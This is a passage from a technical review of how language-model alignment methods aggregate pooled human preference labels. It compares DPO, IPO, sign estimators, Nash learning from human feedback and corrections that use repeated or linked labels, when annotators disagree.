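For the summary lengths, the symmetry condition fails in the comparison between short and medium. Two groups prefer medium by 1 point and one prefers short by 3, so the average is 1/3 in favour of short and the deviations from it are −4/3, −4/3 and 8/3. No group deviates by −8/3 to balance the 8/3. Medium narrowly beats both other lengths, so the sign estimator ranks it first, as DPO does.

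The example that Aouad and colleagues use to introduce the bias of the logistic loss isn't symmetric either. In it, 70% prefer one response by one point and 30% prefer the other. Once the minority's preference exceeds about 2.3 points, its choice has the higher average reward. The sign estimator still ranks the majority's choice higher, because the 0-1 and logistic losses always give the same ranking when there is only one pair.

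Farias calls the symmetry condition relatively mild. It seems a reasonable approximation when many independent tastes are spread around a common centre, but it is a poor one when a small group strongly objects to something that everyone else mildly likes, which is the case that worries people most about pooled labels. Shirali and colleagues conclude that, in general, aligning a model with the average reward requires additional information about annotators. The sign estimator assumes symmetry instead of using that information.

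### What the method gives up

The 0-1 loss discards the size of the differences between scores. In the two-group example, scores of 5, 1 and 0 for y2, y1 and y3 have the same loss as scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0. With beta at 1 and a uniform reference policy, the policy from the first set of scores produces y2 98% of the time and the policy from the second produces it 34% of the time, while the best policy produces it 51% of the time.

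The loss of scale matters less for a reward model that is a weighted sum of features. The boundary between majorities then determines the relative weights, and only one overall multiplier remains unknown. Aouad and colleagues set the length of the weight vector to 1. A larger multiplier has the same effect as a smaller beta, so a developer can reach the same policies by adjusting beta as with the true average. For scores of any other form, the guarantee covers only the order of the responses, which identifies the best response but doesn't determine the probabilities of the others.

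The method also converges slowly. Aouad and colleagues prove that the angle between the estimated and true directions shrinks roughly as the cube root of d/n, where d is now the number of features and n the number of comparisons. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many labels, whereas an ordinary fit with a correct model needs four times as many. The advantage over the logistic loss is that the error keeps shrinking towards zero when the condition holds. Earlier methods that made fewer assumptions had convergence rates that worsened quickly as the number of features grew.

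The proof of the cube-root rate assumes that, in every direction, some annotators have tastes close to the average. Two distant camps with nobody between them violate this assumption, even if they are symmetric. The estimator still converges, but the proof no longer guarantees that rate.

### A test on simulated people

Real annotators' average utilities are unknown, so Aouad and colleagues built a population whose average they could calculate. They selected 200 personas from a published set of more than 2,500 "digital twins", language-model simulations of real Americans who had each answered about 500 survey questions. In earlier research, language models given some of a person's answers predicted that person's other answers with about 88% accuracy.

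The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of each persona's survey and asked which of two chatbot responses that person would find more helpful. They recorded the exact probability it gave to each choice for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They fitted a taste vector to each persona, using 2,880 features from another language model, and took the average of the 200 vectors as the true direction. They then simulated labels from these vectors, with five pairs for each simulated annotator, and trained reward models on the pooled labels.

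With 200,000 labels, the logistic loss produced an average taste vector about 63 degrees from the true one, while the sign estimator's was about 41 degrees away. The logistic model ranked 12% to 13% of the pairs differently from the true average, compared with about 8% for the sign estimator. The paper gives the reduction in disagreement as 29% in one place and about 40% in another.

An error of 41 degrees is still large. If the pairs were spread evenly in all directions, an error of this size would produce disagreement on 23% of them. The observed rate is lower, which shows that most real pairs differ in ways the model judges correctly despite the error. The remaining error could come from slow learning or from the personas' failure to meet the symmetry condition.

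Aouad and colleagues also exaggerated the differences between personas by multiplying the variance of the taste vectors by 12. Disagreement rose to 18.2% for the logistic loss and 11.2% for the sign estimator, which supports their explanation that heterogeneity causes much of the gap between the two methods.

They also compared the sign estimator with an expectation-maximisation method, which uses data on who made each choice. It sorts annotators into K groups, fits a Bradley-Terry model to each group, reassigns every annotator to the model that best explains their choices, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The estimate is the average of the group models, weighted by group size. With K at 2, this method did better than the ordinary logistic fit, but with K at 3 or 5 it got worse. The researchers suggest that smaller groups make the estimates noisier, or that the procedure settles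 on poor groupings. The sign estimator did better than all three versions without using data on who made each choice. However, five comparisons per person give the grouping method very little data, and more labels from each annotator might change the result.

These results show how the method handles disagreement between simulated people whose choices exactly follow the assumed model. Real annotators may differ in other ways, and GPT-4o-mini's portrayal of a persona may not match the person it is based on. A later conference version of the work adds tests on real human-feedback datasets, in which the sign estimator predicted preferences more accurately than the standard method and several approaches that model user groups. However, the 0-1 loss optimises accuracy at predicting choices, and a model can correctly predict the majority's choice even when the average reward favours the other response.

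### From a reward model to a policy

The persona experiment trained reward models and did not go on to train a language model with them. A direct version in the style of DPO is easy to write down, since it only requires putting the implicit reward in place of r. But it would behave differently from DPO. For a pair with win rate p, the smooth loss averages

p + (1 − 2p) · σ(λ · d)

where d is now the score of y minus the score of y′. The loss falls steadily as the majority's choice moves further ahead, so there is no gap at which training would settle. DPO settles at a finite gap, which beta converts into probabilities. Without a separate penalty or a limit on the scores, a policy trained on the smooth loss would move towards giving all its probability to the majority's choice, even when that majority was 50.3%.

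Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Sign-SZPO*, train policies using only the sign of changes in value. Their algorithm estimates whether a policy's value rises or falls and uses that to choose an update that tends to improve the policy. They prove that it converges to a stationary policy, one that small changes would not improve. Their method is for cases where the curve that turns score differences into choices is unknown, but it does not address whether the scores differ between people.

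### Measuring strength with response times

Symmetry is necessary because a choice reveals little about how strongly the annotator feels. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, recover some of that information from how long each annotator takes to choose. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for one option accumulates with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold. The difference between the annotator's scores sets the average rate of accumulation, so people with strong preferences tend to decide faster. The choices alone follow the Bradley-Terry model, and a higher threshold acts like a larger b.

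In the summary-length example, a member of group B, who prefers short to medium by 3 points, would take on average about two-thirds as long to choose between them as a member of group A or C. The pooled win rate of 49.7% does not show this difference. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time. Counting each choice as plus or minus its weight and taking the average gives an unbiased estimate of the average score difference. This holds for any distribution of tastes, symmetric or not, and requires only one label from each anonymous annotator.

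The method itself assumes that all annotators share the same threshold, which the researchers estimate from response times. They tested it on synthetic data and on an existing dataset of intertemporal choices, such as between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. In both, it matched a version given the threshold in advance, while the estimate from choices alone stopped improving at a fixed level of bias. Standard preference datasets do not record response times, so nobody can yet apply the method to them. The method would also be harder to apply to chatbot responses than to payments, because annotators have to read both texts before deciding, and a correction for reading time would have to work for responses of very different lengths.

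## Nash learning and training without a score for each response

The methods so far fit one score to each response and base the policy on those scores. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the scores with a network that reads two responses together and predicts how often annotators prefer one to the other. The method then looks for a policy whose responses no other policy can beat on average. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium, which in game theory means that no player gains by changing strategy alone.

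### A game between two policies

Let p(π over π′) be the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a response drawn from policy π to one drawn from policy π′. The Nash policy solves

max over π, min over π′, of p(π over π′)

Two players each choose a policy, π for the first and π′ for the second. The first player's payoff is p(π over π′) and the second's is 1 − p(π over π′). Since both choose from the same policies, neither can guarantee more than one half. A theorem of John von Neumann's implies that some policy guarantees one half against every opponent, and that policy is the solution.

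When there is a majority winner, the Nash policy always produces it, because any other policy would lose to it on average. The Nash policy therefore produces y2 in the two-group example and medium summaries in the summary-length example. The sign estimator ranks the same responses first.

Neither result depends on the sampling distribution. Munos and colleagues point out that a network that takes both responses as input learns each pair's win rate separately, so showing annotators more pairs that include y3 doesn't change what it should predict about y1 and y2. The sampling distribution still affects how accurate the predictions are. Since y2 wins only 50.2% of its comparisons with y1, underestimating that rate by 0.3 percentage points would make y1 the predicted winner.

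*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) measures a policy's distance from equilibrium as the most a rival could gain against it. This distance indicates little about average reward. Without a penalty, a policy that always wrote short summaries would be only 0.003 from equilibrium, yet its average reward would be a third higher than the equilibrium policy's.

### Preference cycles and maximal lotteries

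*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of majority preferences that no set of scores can represent. Ana ranks three colours in the order red, blue, green. Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. These preferences form a cycle, so no scores can agree with all three majorities. Each person's ranking is consistent, and the cycle comes entirely from pooling their choices.

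A reward model fitted to these choices gives all three colours the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. The Nash policy produces each colour a third of the time. Against any one colour, the policy wins two-thirds of comparisons when it produces the stronger colour, one-third when it produces the weaker one, and half when the colours match, so it wins half the time on average.

Equal scores also make the trained policy unstable. Suppose 34% of a population rank the colours as Ana does, 33% as Bob does and 33% as Carla does. With equal sampling, red has a slightly higher Borda count than the others, and DPO with a very light penalty produces red almost every time. If Bob's ranking were slightly more common instead, DPO would produce green. The Nash policy shifts only a little, to 34% red, 32% blue and 34% green. Munos and colleagues use a similar example to argue that Nash learning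 reflects the diversity of preferences better than a reward model does.

Voting theorists call the Nash policy a maximal lottery, a rule Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 and Peter Fishburn later developed. It selects a probability distribution over candidates that no other distribution beats on average. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning approximates this rule, which they value because it always selects a majority winner when one exists. Exact copies of a response don't affect the outcome for the others, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can change the lottery, however similar they are. For example, if annotators prefer one paraphrase of the winning answer to another 50.1% of the time, the preferred paraphrase gets all the probability.

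*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says researchers turned to the game because preferences can form cycles. It is unclear how often cycles occur in real preference data. Chen and colleagues found few in their HelpSteer test, but they simulated the disagreement.

### With a penalty, the score returns

In practice, developers also penalise the policy for drifting from the reference policy. Munos and colleagues lower the payoff by beta times the first policy's divergence from the reference and raise it by beta times the second's, so the penalty affects both players alike. The penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies with the quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics.

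If the opponent's policy π′ stays fixed, the first player faces the same problem as in RLHF's last stage, with p(y over π′) as the score of response y. At equilibrium the opponent uses the same policy, so

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(p(y over π*) / beta) / Z

Here p(y over π*) is the average win rate of y against the policy's own output. It is a Borda count with the policy as the sampling distribution. IPO's solution has the same form, but its sampling distribution is whatever produced the training data. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes IPO as playing against a fixed opponent, which leaves it with no guarantee against stronger ones.

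The penalty therefore makes the result depend on the reference policy. If the reference policy is uniform in the two-group example, a large beta keeps the policy's output close to uniform, so y3 appears often and y1 is the most likely response, as under DPO and IPO. Response y2 becomes the most likely only when beta falls below about 0.019, where y3 makes up 3.7% of the policy's output, the same share at which DPO's preference switches. At a beta of 0.01, the probabilities of y1, y2 and y3 are about 45%, 54% and 0.5%, and y2 reaches 90% only when beta is around 0.001.

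### Self-play and the scores inside it

The game has too many possible texts to solve directly, so developers approximate the solution by self-play. The model writes a response, an opponent writes another, and the predicted win rate is the reward for a step of reinforcement learning. If the opponent is always the policy's latest version, then in the colour example the policy can cycle from red to green to blue and back to red.

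Munos and colleagues avoid this with Nash-MD (mirror descent), which uses a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy as the opponent. They prove that, when each response's probability can be set separately, the last policy converges to the penalised equilibrium, so developers need not store earlier ones. A variant, Nash-EMA, builds the opponent by averaging the parameters of past policies. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) shows that training each new policy to do best against the latest one also works if preferences are close enough to a difference between two scores. If they were exactly such a difference, the same policy would be best against every opponent, and one step would suffice. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies self-play to image generators and penalises changes between rounds.

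Cai and colleagues sort the later methods by what their proofs guarantee. For SPO and SPPO (both names stand for self-play preference optimisation) and direct Nash optimisation (DNO), the average of the policies from all rounds approaches the equilibrium. For newer methods, including INPO, COMAL, MPO and RSPO, the last policy itself approaches it, which is more useful because developers deploy a single model and can't easily average many.

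Most of these methods still give each response a number during a round. SPO rewards a response with the share of the policy's other responses that it beats, and SPPO trains the model to change a response's log probability in proportion to a similar share. These scores change with the policy, so they don't force preferences into one fixed order. DNO applies a comparison loss like DPO's to fresh responses. Munos and colleagues note that IPO, when trained on the current model's own responses, is a special case of Nash-MD.

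Self-play reduces to optimising a fixed score when the judge is a reward model. If the judge computes every win rate as σ(r(y) − r(y′)), the response with the highest r beats all the others, and the unpenalised Nash policy always produces it. In the two-group example, a judge fitted to equally sampled pooled labels would score y1 highest, so self-play would end at y1, as DPO does. Self-play therefore avoids the Borda order only if the judge compares the two responses directly instead of scoring each one separately.

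### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues compare methods by their distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that in some population the method achieves only half the highest possible average utility. They assume that every annotator's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with sharpness b.

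Their proofs rest on a lemma that encloses the logistic curve between straight lines. Let U be the average utility of a response. Then

p(y over y′) − ½ ≤ (b/4) · U(y) − (σ(b) − ½) · U(y′)

The coefficient b/4 is the slope of the curve at zero, where it is steepest, so an annotator's preference for y raises the win rate by at most b/4 per unit of gap. The coefficient σ(b) − ½ is the average slope between zero and the largest possible gap, so an opposing preference lowers the win rate by at least that much per unit. Averaging over annotators preserves these linear bounds, so the inequality holds for the pooled win rate however annotators differ.

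In Nash learning, the Nash policy never loses on average to the best policy, so the left-hand side is at least zero when the Nash policy replaces y and the best policy replaces y′. Rearranging shows that the best policy's average utility is at most (b/4) / (σ(b) − ½) times that of the Nash policy, or about b/2 times when b is large. If annotators choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, b is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. The bound holds for any sampling distribution and any reference policy. With a penalty for moving away from the reference, the comparison is with the best policy that is no further from the reference than the Nash policy is.

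No method can guarantee a better result if each annotator supplies a single comparison. Suppose b is 4.6 and about 2.3% of annotators give one special response a utility of 1 and all the others 0. Everyone else gives the special response 0 and all the others 0.01. The special response has an average utility of 0.023, against 0.010 for the rest. But every pair splits exactly evenly, so a method can only guess which response is special, and when there are many responses it will usually guess wrong. Even if annotators supply several comparisons each, the same limit applies to methods that seldom choose a response that loses to every other, including Nash learning and reward-model training.

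The Borda count has a weaker guarantee because its winner need not beat the best response head to head, only do better than it against the sampled responses. The proof therefore applies the lemma twice, and the bound is the square of the one for Nash learning, or about 5.5 when b is 4.6. Gölz and colleagues construct populations that show the true figure is at least 3.1 at that value of b, and at least about b when b is large.

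| Method | Worst case without the penalty | Worst case with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About b/2 | About b/2 |
| Reward model or DPO | Between about b and order b² | At least exponential in b if the sampling distribution and reference policy differ; unbounded if pairs are correlated |
| Any method, one comparison per annotator | At least about b/2 | At least about b/2 |

A pair is correlated when its two responses are not drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues warn that such correlation could affect Chatbot Arena's rankings, which also come from a Bradley-Terry fit, because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

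### The construction behind the exponential bound

The exponential bound comes from a case with three responses, here called P, Q and R. The numbers below are adapted from it, with b = 4.6.

| Response | Utility for 96% of annotators | Utility for 4% of annotators | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |

Suppose R makes up 99% of the sampled responses, so annotators mostly see P and Q compared with R. Q wins 4.9% of the time and P only 4.6%. Q's wins come mainly from the minority, who choose it almost every time. P gets about half the minority's votes and an occasional vote from the majority. Q therefore has the higher Borda count and fitted score, although annotators prefer P to Q in 70% of direct comparisons.

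This would do no harm without a penalty, because R has the highest score and the policy would produce it. But suppose the reference policy almost never produces R and splits its output between P and Q. Gölz and colleagues limit drift from the reference policy, which they show is equivalent to a penalty, so that the policy can move freely between P and Q but cannot make R common. Reward-model training and DPO then put nearly all the probability on Q, with an average utility of 0.04. The best policy within the limit produces P and gets about 0.21, 5.2 times as much. Nash learning, with competing policies held to the same limit, compares P with Q directly, and its policy produces P.

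The ratio grows very quickly with b. When b is 10, a minority of 0.02% is enough to put Q ahead, and the ratio is 500, whereas the bound for Nash learning is 5. The construction also works without such uneven sampling of individual responses, since many near-copies of R, each sampled as often as P and Q, have the same effect.

The example above requires a sampling distribution very different from the reference policy. Q falls behind P if R makes up less than about 98% of the samples. If annotators compared the reference policy's own responses, they would mostly see P against Q, and DPO would choose P. Gölz and colleagues don't determine how bad DPO can be when the two distributions match; they know only that the worst case is at least about b. Developers create a mismatch when they fine-tune a model on a public dataset of other models' responses, but it is probably seldom this extreme.

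### What the worst case leaves out

A worst-case bound describes the least favourable population, which real populations may not resemble. In the two-group example with equal sampling and no penalty, DPO's choice has an average reward of 4.5 and the best response has 5, a ratio of 1.11. In the summary-length example, DPO and Nash learning both choose medium, each with a ratio of 1.33.

The size of b also matters, but there is little evidence about it. When the ten participants who judged the same pairs twice had called one response much better, they repeated their choice 73.9% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means they chose the preferred response about 85% of the time. If such pairs span the full range of utility, b is about 1.7, the bound for Nash learning is 1.2, and the Borda bound without a penalty is 1.5. This is a crude estimate from very few people, but it suggests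 that the worst cases for large b may not be relevant.

The ratio also depends on where the utility scale starts, which we can't learn from comparisons. In the earlier population, 90% mildly prefer a response that offends the other 10%. If we add 10 points to everybody's scores so that none is negative, the inoffensive response has 1.06 times the average utility of the other. If we instead set each group's lowest score to zero, the ratio is 2.33. Every annotator's choice probabilities are the same in both versions.

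### Majority rule, cost and the spread of opinion

In that population, Nash learning without a penalty always produces the offensive response, because it is the majority winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard following the majority as a strength. In one of their examples, two people rank the colours red, green, blue and three rank them blue, red, green. The Borda count picks red, while the maximal lottery picks blue, the first choice of three out of five. They argue that a language model should also pick blue. But red is nobody's last choice and blue is the last choice of two people, so the example could equally be used to argue for the Borda count.

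A better defence of Nash learning is that anonymous single comparisons can't show whether the dissenting minority is offended, careless or mildly opposed. Any rule that protected the offended tenth would therefore also give influence to a tenth who barely cared. Among rules restricted to such data, Nash learning has the best worst-case average, but Gölz and colleagues add that a high average is not enough to serve a divided population.

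Nash learning also takes more computation than DPO, because the model must keep generating text during training, which DPO avoids, and an opponent must generate text too. A reward model can score ten responses in ten readings, while comparing every pair takes 45. But training needs only one opponent response for an unbiased, though noisy, estimate of a win rate. It is harder to save effort on the preference model, which must predict accurate percentages for responses nobody has labelled. Training it on majority verdicts discards the difference between a 51% and a 99% preference. Munos and colleagues suggest starting from a language model prompted to compare two answers, then refining it on human labels. They tested their method on summaries of Reddit posts, with another language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. This test can't show whether the method better serves people who disagree.

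The objection most relevant to disagreement is that the Nash policy doesn't reproduce the spread of opinion. It mixes responses when majority preferences form a cycle, but not merely because people disagree. The two groups in the running example have sharply opposed views, yet the policy always produces y2. Halpern and colleagues call the wider problem preference collapse, in which training amplifies majority views and reduces variety.

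The alternative is preference matching, where the ratio of the policy's probabilities for any two responses equals the ratio of annotators' choices between them. If 70% of annotators prefer one of two responses, the policy should produce it 70% of the time. When a single set of scores fits the win rates, a policy proportional to exp(r(y)) does this exactly. DPO with beta at 1 and a uniform reference policy gives such a policy, so its probabilities for the summary lengths reproduce the pooled win rates. A non-uniform reference policy breaks the match. The penalised Nash policy generally doesn't match preferences even with a uniform reference. It needs a beta of about 0.24 to reproduce a 70–30 split and about 0.18 for a 90–10 split, so no single beta reproduces both.

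Matching also reproduces annotators' mistakes. If 10% of annotators choose a wrong answer by mistake, a matching policy gives that answer 10% of the time. No single policy can match a cycle, either. In the colour example, it would have to produce red twice as often as blue, blue twice as often as green, and green twice as often as red. Halpern and colleagues get round this by fitting a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the observed win rates.

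## What anonymous labels cannot show, and what annotator information adds

A policy can match every pooled win rate exactly and still favour the response with the lower average reward, because two populations with different average rewards can produce identical win rates. Anonymous labels contain no further information about the average annotator. To find the best policy for the average reward, a developer must either assume something about the population, as the sign estimator does, or learn something about who made which choice.

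### Different people, identical labels

The summary-length example proves this. Its three groups have conflicting tastes, and their pooled choices are close to even on every pair. Everyone in a second, hypothetical population has the same very slight preference for medium summaries, worth 0.0127 points.

| | Three groups in conflict | One group in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Short over medium | 49.7% | 49.7% |
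| Long over medium | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| Short over long | 50% | 50% |
| Average reward, short and long | 1.33 | 0 |
| Average reward, medium | 1 | 0.0127 |

The match is exact because 0.0127 is the log odds of medium's pooled win rate. Labels from the two populations therefore follow the same distribution, however many a developer collects, and any loss, reward model or voting rule that uses only these labels must treat the two populations alike. But medium summaries have the lowest average reward in the first population and the highest in the second, so every such method ranks them wrongly in at least one. DPO, IPO, the sign estimator and Nash learning all favour medium, which is correct only for the population whose members agree.

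Shirali and colleagues prove a general version, for any choice model in which small changes in scores cause small changes in choice probabilities. If we multiply everyone's scores in any population by 100, and then add people who score every response at zero until they make up 99% of the total, the average rewards stay the same. But the added people split evenly on every pair, so each pooled win rate is within half a percentage point of 50%. A larger multiplier, with a correspondingly larger share of indifferent people, brings the win rates even closer to 50%.

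No method can reliably find the average order from a number of labels that depends only on the average rewards, because some populations produce labels that are almost indistinguishable from coin tosses. With three responses there are six possible orders, and a population with any of them can produce such labels. Given coin tosses, a method must return at least one of the six orders no more than a sixth of the time, so for some populations with that order it does little better than guessing.

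The problem this proof identifies doesn't depend on a few people having extreme preferences, since the summary-length example needs no score above 4. Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier proved a version of the result for annotators who always choose the response they score higher, and Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang extended it to the Bradley-Terry model.

According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), comparisons determine the probability of each choice on each pair, whether or not a Bradley-Terry model can represent those probabilities. This is enough to predict how a random annotator will vote, but the average reward also depends on how the probabilities vary from person to person.

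Anonymous labels cannot show that variation either. The groups' leads for short over medium are −1, 3 and −1 points, with a variance of 3.56, while the variance in the population that agrees is zero. Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator, meaning a method that minimises a sum of losses over the data points, can recover the variance from anonymous labels. When the two responses in each pair are independent draws, the expected loss depends on the population only through the pooled win rate, whatever loss the developer chooses. This rules out improving DPO by adding a variance term estimated from the same labels.

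### Asking the same person twice

Asking annotators to judge the same pair twice can distinguish the two populations. Two different annotators comparing a short summary with a medium one disagree half the time in either population. If one annotator compares them twice, answering independently each time, the two answers differ 29% of the time in the divided population and 50% of the time in the other.

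Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, give a general way to measure this. They code a choice of one response as +1 and of the other as −1, and take each annotator's long-run average. The variance of these averages across annotators is the persistent part of the disagreement. They prove that this variance is exactly twice the gap between how often two people disagree and how often one person disagrees with themselves. In the divided population the gap is 0.208 and the persistent part is 0.415, while in the other population both are zero.

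A third possible cause of an even vote is that annotators have no preference. Repeated labels don't distinguish these people from people who waver. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting annotators abstain does, and that a developer needs both repeats and abstentions to distinguish all three causes. In simulations with 512 anonymous labels per question, a rule that used only those labels did little better than chance at deciding whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalise the response or ask for more information. The rule identified all three cases reliably when it also had a small set of repeated labels and another with an abstention option. The simulated annotators followed the theory exactly, so these results confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about real annotators.

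Repeated labels from real annotators are harder to interpret, because people remember what they said. An annotator who repeats an arbitrary first answer to be consistent looks like someone with a firm view. Gölz and colleagues allow for this in their model, where a person's answers to the same question may be perfectly correlated. A second label then adds no information, and the measured persistent disagreement is too high.

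### A correction to DPO from linked labels

Shirali and colleagues use the same kind of information to adjust DPO. Their method needs pairs of labels known to come from the same person, but the two labels can be on different questions. Most annotators make many comparisons, so a developer could often get these pairs by keeping an identifier that links each person's choices.

The first step is to train a joint-likelihood model, a network that reads two comparisons and predicts the probability that a single annotator would choose the first response in both. Giving it the same comparison twice yields the quantities the correction requires. In the summary example, an annotator picks short over medium both times with probability 0.351, and picks short first and then medium with probability 0.146. The two sum to the pooled win rate of 0.497. Subtracting the square of the win rate from 0.351 leaves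 0.104, the variance of the annotators' choice probabilities.

DPO needs the variance of annotators' scores. The method estimates it by dividing the variance of their choice probabilities by the square of the logistic curve's slope at the average lead. At a lead of 1/3 the slope is 0.243, and the estimated variance is 1.76. This is about half the true value of 3.56, because group B's 3-point lead lies where the curve is much flatter.

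The corrected prediction for a win rate is

σ(h) + (α/2) · σ″(h) · V

where h is the difference between the two implicit rewards, V is the variance, σ″ is the curvature of the logistic function and α sets the strength of the correction. DPO is the case where α is 0, and the theory suggests 1. The extra term is negative when h is positive, since the curve bends downwards there and disagreement pulls the average vote back towards even. Training then maximises the probability of the recorded choices, as in DPO. The formula can fall below zero when the correction is strong, so the researchers put a floor under it.

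At the correct lead of 1/3, DPO's formula predicts that short wins 58.3% of comparisons with medium. With α = 1 and the true variance, the corrected formula predicts 51.1%, much closer to the actual 49.7%. With the estimated variance of 1.76, it predicts 54.7%.

The formula's better prediction at the right answer does not ensure that training finds that answer. The curvature is zero when h is zero, so the formula predicts an even vote for equal scores, however large the variance. While α · V is below 4, the prediction is below one half only when h is negative. Medium wins slightly more than half of its comparisons, so it must still get the higher score. With α at 1 and the true variance, the fitted gap in medium's favour is about 0.11, larger than DPO's 0.013. With the estimated variance, the gap is about 0.02.

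A stronger correction gets past this limit, but the labels for this pair no longer determine a single answer. With α at 2 and the true variance, the observed win rate fits equally well if short leads by 0.02, if short leads by 1.58 or if medium leads by 1.61.

Shirali and colleagues nevertheless report good results in their simulated circle of 40 responses, where DPO had favoured the centre. With α at 1, the corrected version already favoured the outer positions, as the best policy does, and larger values of α brought it closer to that policy. Each response can be paired with 39 others, so its score is a compromise between many pairs, and better predictions on some of them can change the overall order. A larger α may also help by compensating for the underestimated variance. In the summary example, doubling α would compensate for it almost exactly.

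### How many labels from one person are enough

Two labels per person are not always enough to determine whether y leads on average, whatever formula is used. Suppose a quarter of annotators choose y over y′ 95% of the time, and the rest choose it 35% of the time. The pooled win rate is 50%, but y's average lead is 0.27 points because the quarter with the strong preference outweighs the others. If we swap the names of the two responses, a quarter choose y 5% of the time and the rest 65%. The pooled win rate and the distribution of label pairs stay the same, but y's average lead becomes −0.27.

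Two labels from each person don't distinguish these populations either, because in both an annotator picks y twice with probability 0.3175 and y′ twice with the same probability. A third label does distinguish them, because an annotator picks y all three times with probability 0.247 in the first population and 0.206 in the second.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out the general rule. They study leaderboards that rank language models, but the same mathematics applies to ranking responses. If an annotator chooses y with probability p, the probability of any particular sequence of d answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d. The data therefore determine only the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d. The average lead is the average of log(p / (1 − p)), which is not a polynomial, so two populations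 can have the same first d averages but different rankings of the responses.

The hidden difference shrinks quickly as d grows. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, each extra label multiplies it by roughly tanh(b/4), which is 0.82 when b is 4.6 and 0.40 when b is 1.7. The number of repeated labels needed from each person therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1 over the smallest gap in average utility. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better.

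A method has to be well designed to reach that rate. The obvious approach is to estimate each annotator's lead by maximum likelihood, limit it to the possible range and average the results. Limiting the estimates biases them, however, and the number of repeats this approach needs grows with the square of 1 over the gap. One of their alternatives scores an annotator who picks y in w of d comparisons as

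(H(w) − H(d − w)) / b

where H(k) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, and H(0) is 0. The average of these scores approaches the true average lead as d grows.

In the summary example, with unlimited annotators, the average score for short over medium is −0.006 with one label per person and −0.010 with two. With three it is 0.004, and short correctly ranks ahead of medium from then on. Estimating the size of the lead takes many more labels. With ten, the average score is 0.16, about half the true lead of 1/3.

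Few datasets come close to this. Aiyer and Shao note that the January 2024 data from Chatbot Arena contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average, and most of those would concern different prompts. Another of their methods stops at a random number of repeats and gives extra weight to long runs of the same choice. In one set of simulations it used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person and task on average, though a few cases required more. All their methods assume that b is known and the same for everybody, and that repeated answers are independent. The independence assumption is doubtful, because someone asked to compare the same two summaries ten times would surely notice the repetition.

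### A label from every type

A developer who knows each annotator's type can avoid repeated questions by collecting one label per type for every comparison. Shirali and colleagues derive a loss that uses only the comparisons on which every type agrees. It finds the best policy for the average reward, assuming that the types are equally common and that annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

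The three summary-length groups show why it works. All three choose short over medium with probability 0.269 × 0.953 × 0.269, or 0.0689. All three choose medium with probability 0.731 × 0.047 × 0.731, or 0.0253. They are therefore unanimous in about 9.4% of comparisons, and in those the odds in favour of short are 2.72 to 1. This number is e, because the odds of a unanimous vote are the product of the groups' own odds, which is

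exp(−1 + 3 − 1) = exp(1)

Dividing the log odds by the number of groups gives 1/3, which is the true average lead.

The loss applies this calculation to training. For each unanimous comparison, it is

−log σ(U · h)

where U is the number of types and h is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Comparisons with any disagreement contribute nothing. With one type, U is 1 and the formula is DPO's loss. In the 40-response world, training with this loss came close to the best policy, and the researchers attribute the small remaining errors to limited data and imperfect optimisation.

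This approach discards nine comparisons in ten, and more in the two-group example, where groups A and B agree about y1 and y2 in only 0.9% of comparisons. But those rare agreements contain a lot of information. About 20 of them would put y2's lead two standard errors from zero. Collecting 20 takes roughly 2,200 comparisons, or 4,500 labels, while the sign estimator needs about 225,000 labels.

The waste grows with the number of types. If ten types were close to indifferent about a pair, all ten would agree in about one comparison in 500. The unanimity loss would then need about 50 times as many labels as a method that estimated each type's preference separately.

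### Why a direct loss must ignore disagreement

Shirali and colleagues proved that, if choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, no loss of a certain form can find the same policy without discarding comparisons. The result applies to losses that are summed over comparisons, where each comparison has one label from each annotator type and the types are equally common. The loss must also depend on a comparison only through the probabilities that the trained and reference policies give to the two responses. Any such loss that approaches the best policy as the data grow must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree.

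The summary groups illustrate the reason. Dividing the frequency of any pattern of votes by the frequency with which all three groups choose medium gives the exponential of the sum of the leads of the groups that chose short. When all three chose short, that sum is three times the average lead, so the ratio depends only on the average, whereas when only group A chose short, it depends only on group A's lead.

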